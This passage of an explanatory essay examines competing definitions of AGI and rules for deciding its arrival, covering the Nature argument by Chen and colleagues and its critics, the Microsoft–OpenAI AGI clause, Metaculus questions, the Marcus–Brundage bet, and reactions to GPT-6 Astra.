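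Adoption can also make a system look better than it is. A company might replace its call center with an AI that costs a tenth as much, even though customers like it less. The AI would then be doing the work without outperforming the people it replaced. The $100 billion profit standard has the same weakness.

The case for requiring adoption is that it provides better evidence than a demonstration. A demonstration may leave out the difficult customers, missing files and changes of plan of an ordinary working week, while a firm that has relied on a system for a year has seen how well it handles them. Trials in real workplaces can supply much of this evidence before the whole economy changes. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a process instead of taking over a person's part in it. A firm that reorganizes its accounts around an AI may no longer have anything that corresponds to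 the accountant's ten tasks, in which case nobody can say whether the AI does them better.

The charter's definition does poorly on the four conditions. It isn't exact enough for a machine like the one in the example, and whether a machine meets it can change as wages and jobs change. OpenAI wrote the definition and sells the systems, so others have reason to reject the result. The company may also lose interest in the term. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up in its headline as "Less AGI, more power question". In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when and why it changes its operating principles, which would help outsiders notice a new definition but would not stop the company from adopting one.

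Job-based definitions can meet the evidence condition more easily than the others, because governments already collect figures on occupations, hours and wages. A national statistics office could publish a list of occupations with their wages for one year, and employers could compare work by people and machines without knowing which was which. If machines did better in occupations that together paid more than half of all wages on the list, the answer to "Has AGI arrived?" would be yes, and later changes in the economy would not reverse it.

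## Judging by clear cases instead of a definition

Answering yes or no to whether AGI has arrived by using a definition requires a threshold, and people disagree about where to put it. Some philosophers and scientists think they don't need a threshold. Anyone can see that a man with no hair is bald without deciding how many hairs a bald man can have. People might recognize a generally intelligent machine in the same way, by comparing it with clear cases.

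In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig took a step toward judging by clear cases. They wrote that chatbots had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, even though the chatbots invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later machines far exceeded its speed, memory and reliability.

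Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the important difference is between systems that do only the tasks their engineers planned for and systems that can attempt any task a user describes. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model can try this from the description alone. They also think general intelligence should be scored on several dimensions instead of judged with a single yes or no, which fits awkwardly with their title, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". The comparison with ENIAC is also limited, because engineers can say which kinds of instruction made ENIAC general, but researchers have no agreed list of what makes intelligence general.

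### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* that February. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment).

They start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But they think "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They therefore rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. A system needs enough breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning,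 and enough depth, meaning strong performance in each. The clear cases show roughly how much is enough.

Their argument has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Fairness requires us to judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard.
5. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

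Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the authors' university, describes three tiers of evidence for the fourth premise.

| Tier | What a system has to do | Did the best models of early 2026 do it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reason competently in creative and practical tasks | Yes |
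| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Chen and colleagues don't treat any single test as decisive, but think the evidence accumulates. Very few people reach the third tier, so they don't require it. They also don't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task. For example, nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

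They also accuse critics of making a harder demand after each AI success. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a blog post about the article, lists these added demands, such as flawless reasoning and major scientific discoveries, and quotes the reply that "a definition that excludes essentially all humans is not a definition of general intelligence." This is a good reply to anyone who makes those demands, but it does not answer several of the critics below, whose objections never depended on how much machines could do.

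### Whether people have it, and how we can tell

Gopnik rejects the first premise, that people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, also dismisses the concept. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered LeCun by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the denial of general intelligence in people coherent and interesting but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Setting it aside is reasonable if the question is whether machines have whatever intelligence people have, but if Gopnik is right, that intelligence should not be called general.

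In *Turing cycles*, Magnus adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a name that makes people think of robots like C-3PO. A reader who accepts every premise could still read more into the conclusion than the argument supports.

In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser attacks the second premise. He argues that nobody can detect intelligence without first saying what it is, and that the starting definition does not explain this. If "cognitive tasks" are the tasks that require intelligence, the definition is circular. He also finds it too broad, because a simulation of intelligence could meet it. Such a definition cannot show that a machine is really intelligent, just as defining gold as a yellow metal cannot show that a miner has found gold instead of pyrite. Feser holds that intelligence consists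 in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

Chen and colleagues would answer that people recognize clear cases without exact boundaries. The history of gold partly supports them. Long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, people told gold from pyrite by comparing doubtful lumps with samples they trusted. They could not rely on color, so they scratched the lumps on a stone, where gold leaves a yellow streak and pyrite leaves a dark one. People can therefore detect something without a full account of what it is, but they need a test that its likely imitations fail.

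Feser thinks no such test is necessary for AI, because engineers designed it only to simulate intelligence. He compares AI to stage magic. However good a magician's tricks look, we know they are not real magic, because they rely on ordinary methods such as sleight of hand. The comparison assumes that intelligence, like magic, cannot come from ordinary methods. Real magic would have to break the laws of nature, but as far as anyone knows, brains produce intelligence without breaking them.

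### The same standard for machines

People who study minds distinguish competence, an ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics in an exam may perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) supports the demand for fairness by arguing that psychologists allow for both kinds of error in people, while AI researchers readily suspect that a language model succeeded without competence but seldom ask whether something irrelevant caused it to fail.

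The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Chen and colleagues apply fairness wrongly. In a comment on Daily Nous, he argues that when we judge a person intelligent, we rely not only on their behavior but also on knowing that a human brain produced it, and we infer that other people do roughly what we do. We know that a computer came about in a very different way, so the same behavior is weaker evidence of intelligence. Similarly, he can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that people had been making convincing imitations.

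Suppose all real apples look real, and so do nine out of ten wax ones. If one apple in a thousand is wax, an apple that looks real has about a 99.9 percent chance of being real. If half of them are wax, the chance is only about 53 percent, even though the apple looks the same. An apple's origin can affect how likely it is to be wax, so taking origin into account is not prejudice.

Maudlin is right about this, and the third premise needs correcting. Machines may have to provide more evidence than people do, such as answers to new questions, but not an unlimited amount.

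Maudlin goes further. He told another commenter that no performance, however good, would persuade him by itself, because a lookup table could produce the same output. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. Everyone can agree that the table is unintelligent because it is defined as only looking up replies, but language models are not defined that way. Maudlin also requires a machine to work in a way appropriately similar to ours, while admitting that nobody yet knows how we do it. Until someone finds out, nobody can fully check whether a machine meets his requirement.

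In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equally mysterious black boxes. He argues that when we credit people with intelligence, we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we do have one for models, because engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To establish AGI, he would want evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behavior. He expands on this in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, where he distinguishes a system that is merely complex from one that is mysterious.

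If we take Vannacci's condition literally, no computer program could meet it, since everything a program does results from its mechanism and its input. He says such proof is possible in principle, but it is hard to see what it would look like. His explanation is also less complete than it seems. Evolution shaped brains by favoring survival and reproduction, but knowing this does not tell us how someone proves a theorem. Likewise, knowing that engineers trained a network to predict text does not tell us how it makes its predictions. Leon Bergen said of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful."

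A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on a philosophy blog, points out that newer models train not only by predicting existing text but also by practicing on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. The commenter also cites research on the inner workings of language models that suggests they sometimes plan before they write. Such research is like cutting the apple open. If it showed that a model solved new problems by steps that amounted to reasoning, Maudlin would have less reason for doubt.

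Salvaggio (2026) raises a related objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks like a thinking person's work, so he considers it circular to take that appearance as evidence of thought. The objection is strong against the first tier, which is mostly conversation, but weaker against tasks with results that people can check, because a false proof is false however thoughtful it sounds. Salvaggio accepts that if a machine's code runs, the machine works for coding tasks, though he would not call it intelligent.

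### Whether the models meet the standard

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus dispute the fourth premise in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their short reply in Nature. They mainly argue that good performance on tasks, even many tasks, is different from flexible competence, the ability to cope when circumstances change.

They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdict but judged in different ways. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer, even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. In reply to complaints that AI makes false statements, Chen and colleagues say that people also have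 false memories and assert them confidently. That shows that mistakes alone do not rule out intelligence, but it does not explain why the models responded less to warnings than people did.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on final answers, but not against inferring intelligence from behavior. Withholding judgment is also behavior, and the researchers found the difference by observing it. They needed more varied tests. A single failure also proves little. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes researchers who conclude that a model lacks an ability because it fails some version of a task. That inference would be valid only if a model had to either have an ability at the human level or lack it entirely.

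Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite an economist's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66 percent to productivity over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence because it is a forecast and depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do.

They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments and kept broadly that meaning for years. But early definitions varied. Gubrud defined AGI partly by the tasks at which machines could replace people, and Goertzel's survey found several competing approaches. Still, most early users of the term expected AGI to handle unfamiliar situations. Chen accepts this, since he told Johnson that the real question was whether models display the "flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought."

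The two sides therefore disagree partly about facts. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and colleagues point to models that solved new, unpublished mathematical problems. Their critics answer that models that solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly searched and recombined known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Testing models on new problems can help settle this, but the answer for the models of early 2026 may not hold for later ones.

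Other objections concern which tasks the standard should include. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues begin with a human-centered definition based on the tasks a human can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks require a body. Chen and colleagues argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent but would not have *general* intelligence by their definition, because it could not do everything that people do with their bodies.

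Chen and colleagues could say that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions. Either answer would preserve the definition, but the first requires them to explain what "cognitive" means, which is what Feser asked for, and the second requires them to say how many exceptions are too many. The clear cases don't settle either question, because people have bodies and calculators do not act in the world, and neither case shows how to classify a system that can reason but not act.

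The same thing happens with autonomy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not form independent goals, but compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that nobody has specified the task in a new situation, so a *generally* intelligent system must be able to work out for itself what is worth doing, and that otherwise the general intelligence belongs to the user. Both sides can agree on everything the models do and still disagree about whether general intelligence includes the ability to decide what is worth doing.

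### A mathematician without lasting memory

A hypothetical model solves new mathematical problems as well as an expert and can also write, program and give sensible advice. It can pick up an unfamiliar method during a conversation, but forgets it when the conversation ends. GPT-5's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' test had roughly this pattern. The next table compares the hypothetical model with two clear cases and with a mathematician who has severe amnesia.

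| | Healthy mathematician | Mathematician with amnesia | Model | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves new problems in many fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks up a method during a conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers the method a week later | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forms goals unprompted | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The model matches the healthy mathematician in two rows and the calculator in the other two. If all four rows have the same weight, it is equally similar to both clear cases. Someone who gives more weight to solving problems will say it has general intelligence, and someone who gives more weight to memory and goals will say it does not.

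*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an online essay, takes the second view because, like Chollet, it ties intelligence to efficient learning. According to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, Altman also said at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. Chen and colleagues answer a similar objection by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that models learned slowly in the past, but it does not help a model that can no longer learn anything lasting. A chess master who forgot every new game would likewise fall behind once opponents found new openings.

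The amnesiac mathematician is a difficult case for people who think general intelligence requires memory. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs memory, and says that people with such deficits can still have general intelligence. Most people would agree about the patient. But the model matches the patient in three of the four rows, so anyone who says the model lacks general intelligence because it lacks memory has to explain why the patient doesn't. They could point to the patient's goals or to a lifetime of learning before the illness, but then they would be relying on something other than memory.

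The method of clear cases answers the question for a system that resembles people, or one that resembles a calculator, in every respect that either side considers important. If a system resembles people in some of these respects and a calculator in others, people have to decide which similarities count and how much, which is the same choice they would make in writing a definition. Chen and colleagues still have to make this choice, even if they don't set an exact threshold.

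Clear cases are still useful for checking definitions. A definition of general intelligence is too strict if it excludes nearly all people and too loose if it includes a pocket calculator. Many definitions pass both checks but differ on whether the model without lasting memory qualifies.

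## Rules fixed in advance: contracts, forecasts and bets

Two companies that sign a contract about AGI can't leave borderline cases open, because one may owe the other money. Forecasters and bettors can't leave them open either. All of them need a resolution rule, which is written in advance and specifies what evidence settles the question and who judges it.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

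OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields of study than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI's charter, published the year before, defined AGI by economically valuable work instead. A system with expert knowledge of physics, law and music could meet the announcement's description and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

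According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, which would then fall outside Microsoft's licenses. The board had a large stake in that decision. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The two companies signed another agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds a second condition in its account of the same report: the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Under that version,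 a very profitable system that could do only a few jobs would not count.

The reported wording refers to the *ability* to make profits rather than to actual profits, which an accountant could check. Deciding whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion requires a forecast, and OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a profit until 2029. As a commercial term, the condition let Microsoft keep its rights until those systems could earn the investors' full return.

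On 28 October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement. Under the new terms, according to OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. The next table compares the October terms with the revised deal that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

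| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
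| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, effectively confirmed this in September 2026, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites Axios.

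The announced payments and licenses therefore no longer depend on AGI. Brockman's remark suggests that the research rights don't either, but this is less certain because OpenAI has not published the contract and the April announcement doesn't mention those rights. Microsoft and OpenAI replaced most of their rule with dates, which nobody has to interpret, before they had to find out whether the rule worked.

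In February 2026 Amazon committed to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI if certain conditions were met, and GeekWire found that one of them is redacted in the public filing. The Verge and others speculated that the redacted condition was the achievement of AGI. Altman indicated otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

### What a panel can settle

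The panel of October 2025 would have improved on a board that judged its own company. OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI because it owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. On revenue of $20 billion, a declaration that the panel accepted would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion a year, so Microsoft had an equally strong reason to resist. A panel that both companies accepted could have given them a binding verdict.

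Such a verdict settles who is right under the contract, but not what AGI means. Suppose a panel of five honest, competent people has to apply OpenAI's charter to the machine in the invented economy of programmers and cleaners. The machine was better than people at 63 percent of the tasks, but those tasks took up only 40 percent of working hours. Three members count tasks and two count hours, so the panel finds by three votes to two that AGI has arrived. If someone who counts hours had replaced one of the three, the panel would have reached the opposite verdict about the same machine.

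The choice of members therefore matters a great deal. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article from the week of the agreement, pointed out that the companies had not said who would choose the panel. The panel could also act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had kept quiet, for instance to avoid alarming regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. Waiting until then would let OpenAI choose a definition it had already met.

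### Forecasting questions that outlive their tests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, avoids the word "AGI" in the conditions of its two best-known questions on the subject. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and the other when the first general one will. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
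|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU benchmark and 90% on average |
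| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first try |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

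In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, "it" is the trophy. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Both Metaculus questions also exclude a bundle of separate programs, one for each condition. The same system has to be able to explain its SAT answers, for example, and report its progress in the game.

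These conditions are far more exact than OpenAI's charter, but one refers to the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test for chatbots that was last held in 2019. No program ever won its silver prize. The phrase "of the type" allows another test to take its place, so the question can still resolve, but somebody has to decide which tests are similar enough. Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real humans, might qualify. A forecaster could reasonably reject it, however, on the grounds that five-minute conversations are too short.

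The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was a sensible precaution against memorization when developers usually built a system for an exam by training it on past papers. They now train language models on a large part of the public internet, which contains many more than ten SAT exams. A model could solve every problem on a new exam and still break the rule because it was trained on too many old ones. The question would then stay open for a reason unrelated to the model's mathematical ability.

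A benchmark can also contain mistakes, as MMLU does. Suppose the official answers to 30 of 100 questions in one subject are wrong. A system that always gives the correct answer would score about 70 percent in that subject and fail the condition, which requires 75. A less able system that had memorized the official answers would pass. These errors hardly mattered when people wrote the condition, because few systems came close to such scores.

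The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asks when most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This rule does not rely on a test that may become outdated or a contest that may end, and the members can consider evidence that nobody foresaw. But the answer depends on the members' judgment, because even if they all read the same definition, each has to decide whether a particular machine meets it.

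Imagine a panel of 100 people who hold three different standards for AGI. Forty would accept a machine that arrives in 2028, another 15 would wait for one that arrives in 2033, and 45 insist on physical skills that no machine has until 2045. A majority therefore first agrees in 2033 that AGI has arrived. If ten of the most lenient members had declined to join and ten people with the strictest standard had taken their places, there would have been no majority until 2045, even though the machines and each person's standard were the same.

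The AI effect could delay agreement further if members stopped counting abilities as intelligence once machines had them. Forecasters have to predict this too, so a forecast of a late date may mean that they expect machines to improve slowly or experts to be hard to convince. Metaculus's conditions avoid this problem because they stay the same whatever people come to think of them, but for the same reason they are not updated when a contest they rely on closes.

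### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet at 10:1 odds. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges decides:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow it, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
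2. Read a new mainstream novel and answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with someone who is not an expert.
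7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize quality with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries that change a field and deserve a Nobel Prize, again on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can verify.

Most adults can do the first two tasks, and many can do the third and fourth. The legal briefs, the code and the proofs require professional training. Very few people, even among professional writers and scientists, can do tasks 7, 8 or 9, as several readers pointed out in comments on the announcement. One of them told Marcus that the terms probably favored him.

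Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and the list has only seven besides these three, so AI must manage at least one of the three. He would lose even if a machine could follow films, learn games, practice law, write large programs and formalize proofs, as long as it did none of the three. The bet is still fair, because he accepted the terms and the odds. But a win for Marcus would not show that AI had failed to reach the level of an ordinary person, or even of most professionals.

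Readers also found gaps in the terms. One complained that the bet does not require a system to repeat its successes, so a single lucky result might count. If a system writes a brief without invented cases only 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten briefs is clean is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it needed nine clean briefs out of ten, its chance would be about four in a million. The word "reliably" applies to the code but not the briefs, so the judges will have to decide how many attempts a system gets.

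Another reader noted that a 10,000-line program can be easy or very hard to write, depending on the language and the purpose. A third thought that a specialized program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might make the Nobel-level discovery. If the judges accepted different specialized programs for different tasks, Brundage could win without a general system. Requiring a single system, as Metaculus does, would prevent this.

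A reader worried about films that even people find ambiguous. The reply was that the judges have broad discretion, and that "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side, could be a great answer. This discretion protects against absurd results, such as a machine failing because it admits that a director left the ending open. It also makes the outcome depend partly on who the judges are, as it would have with Microsoft and OpenAI's panel.

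### An audit for definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the 2026 preprint that recommends auditing who controls a definition, also provides a procedure for doing so. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, calls it DAF-AGI. It does not decide what AGI is. A government or a court would use it to judge whether a proposed definition is fit to produce a public verdict. It has five criteria, and a definition scores low, partial or high on each:

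- **Operationalizability:** whether people can turn the definition into a test whose outcome competent parties would agree on.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across very different fields, fixed before anyone sees how a system performs.
- **Explicitness on autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals. A definition can answer either way and score well, but it can't leave the matter open.
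- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies what counts as achievement, including which people a machine has to match.
- **Procedural stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, and whether revisions apply only to later cases.

Aguilera Briones does not add up the scores, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The popular idea that AGI means outperforming people at many cognitive tasks gets "low" on generality, autonomy and the reference standard.

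A separate audit of the institutions around the definition records who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the rule, and both had billions of dollars at stake. A panel was to certify the result, and the companies announced no means of appeal. They could revise the rule whenever both agreed, as they did six months later, and outsiders relying on the panel to announce AGI had no say in the change.

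Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them, and he acknowledges in the preprint that independent scorers still have to test the procedure. Those scorers could easily disagree with him. He gives the charter only "partial" on autonomy because he thinks it doesn't state its position, yet the charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous systems". Another scorer might give it "high", or might keep "partial" for a different reason, that "highly" is vague. If two people scored at random and used the three levels equally often, they would agree a third of the time, so a test would have to show much better agreement than that.

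Aguilera Briones's criteria also suit only definitions meant to produce binding verdicts. He says that a definition meant to trigger safety measures early could reasonably accept more false alarms. None of the five criteria directly requires that a test still measure what its author intended. Metaculus's limit on SAT exams, for example, is explicit and applies the same way every year, but it no longer serves its original purpose.

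### What a good rule contains

Insurers have dealt with a similar choice. A catastrophe bond pays an insurance company after a disaster such as a hurricane. Reuters reports that vague terms in early bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Issuers have since moved toward conditions that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs do much the same when they tie payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

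An exact condition can give the wrong result. If a storm destroys a city but passes 40 miles from the weather station, the instrument may record too little wind and the insurer gets nothing. The insurer accepts that risk in exchange for a quick answer that nobody can dispute. People who fix a rule for AGI take a larger risk of the same kind. The relationship between wind and damage hardly changes in ten years, but a new training method can immediately make a test score a poor measure of general ability. A judge with discretion could correct for this, but the loser would have reason to suspect that the judge had moved the threshold.

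A good resolution rule can reduce the risk on both sides:

- **It is public before the evidence comes in.** Outsiders could not check the 2023 contract's definition of AGI because they had never seen it.
- **It states its purpose.** Judges can then tell when a test has stopped serving that purpose, as with the limit on SAT exams.
- **It specifies the system and the conditions.** These include whether one system has to do everything, which tools and human help it may have, how many attempts it gets, how often it must succeed, and which people it has to match.
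- **It names judges without a stake in the result.** It also says who appoints them, what they may decide for themselves, and whether anyone can appeal.
- **It has a plan for broken tests.** If a contest closes or an answer key turns out to be wrong, the rule names a replacement or cancels that condition.
- **It has an end date.** "Not yet" can then become "no, not by the end of 2027".
- **It leaves earlier verdicts alone.** People who want a better test can write a new question, and the old one keeps its answer.

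Suppose a national statistics office announces in 2027 that it will test AI systems in December 2030 on 300 office tasks, drawn at random from work that people did in 2026 and kept secret until the test. A single system must do every task three times without help. Judges compare its work with a typical experienced worker's, without knowing which is which. The answer is yes if the system does at least as well all three times on at least 270 tasks. If more than 30 tasks turn out to be faulty, the office cancels the test and reports no result. An employer could learn a good deal from either answer. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to learn a new job over several months would learn much less, and would have to write a different rule before 2030.

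## One system under many definitions: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, some people had announced that AGI had arrived, others had denied it, and others had argued that nobody could tell. They had not agreed beforehand on a rule for deciding, and some never said what they meant by AGI.

### Who said that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch briefing but ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He also suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI began with this model.

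The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published an assessment of the claims on 10 September. It quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," and cites an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. That sentence does not appear in the interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. Brockman said there that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold." He seems to have made the stronger remark elsewhere, since Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that he personally thought "we're there." Horne adds that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here.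 Experts disagree* (2026).

On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there. Huang gave no definition of AGI, and he had a large financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

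Huang had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved. He accepted a definition of AGI as an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, which is a weak definition because a single commercial success would satisfy it. According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. A week after the announcement, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that recent research papers contradicted him. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

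### Who said that it had not

ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most widely quoted evidence, wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said ARC Prize did not yet have the evidence to make that claim.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but he did not name an example.

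Goertzel, who had used the model, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and only did things he could do himself, though faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet still learn and reason better.

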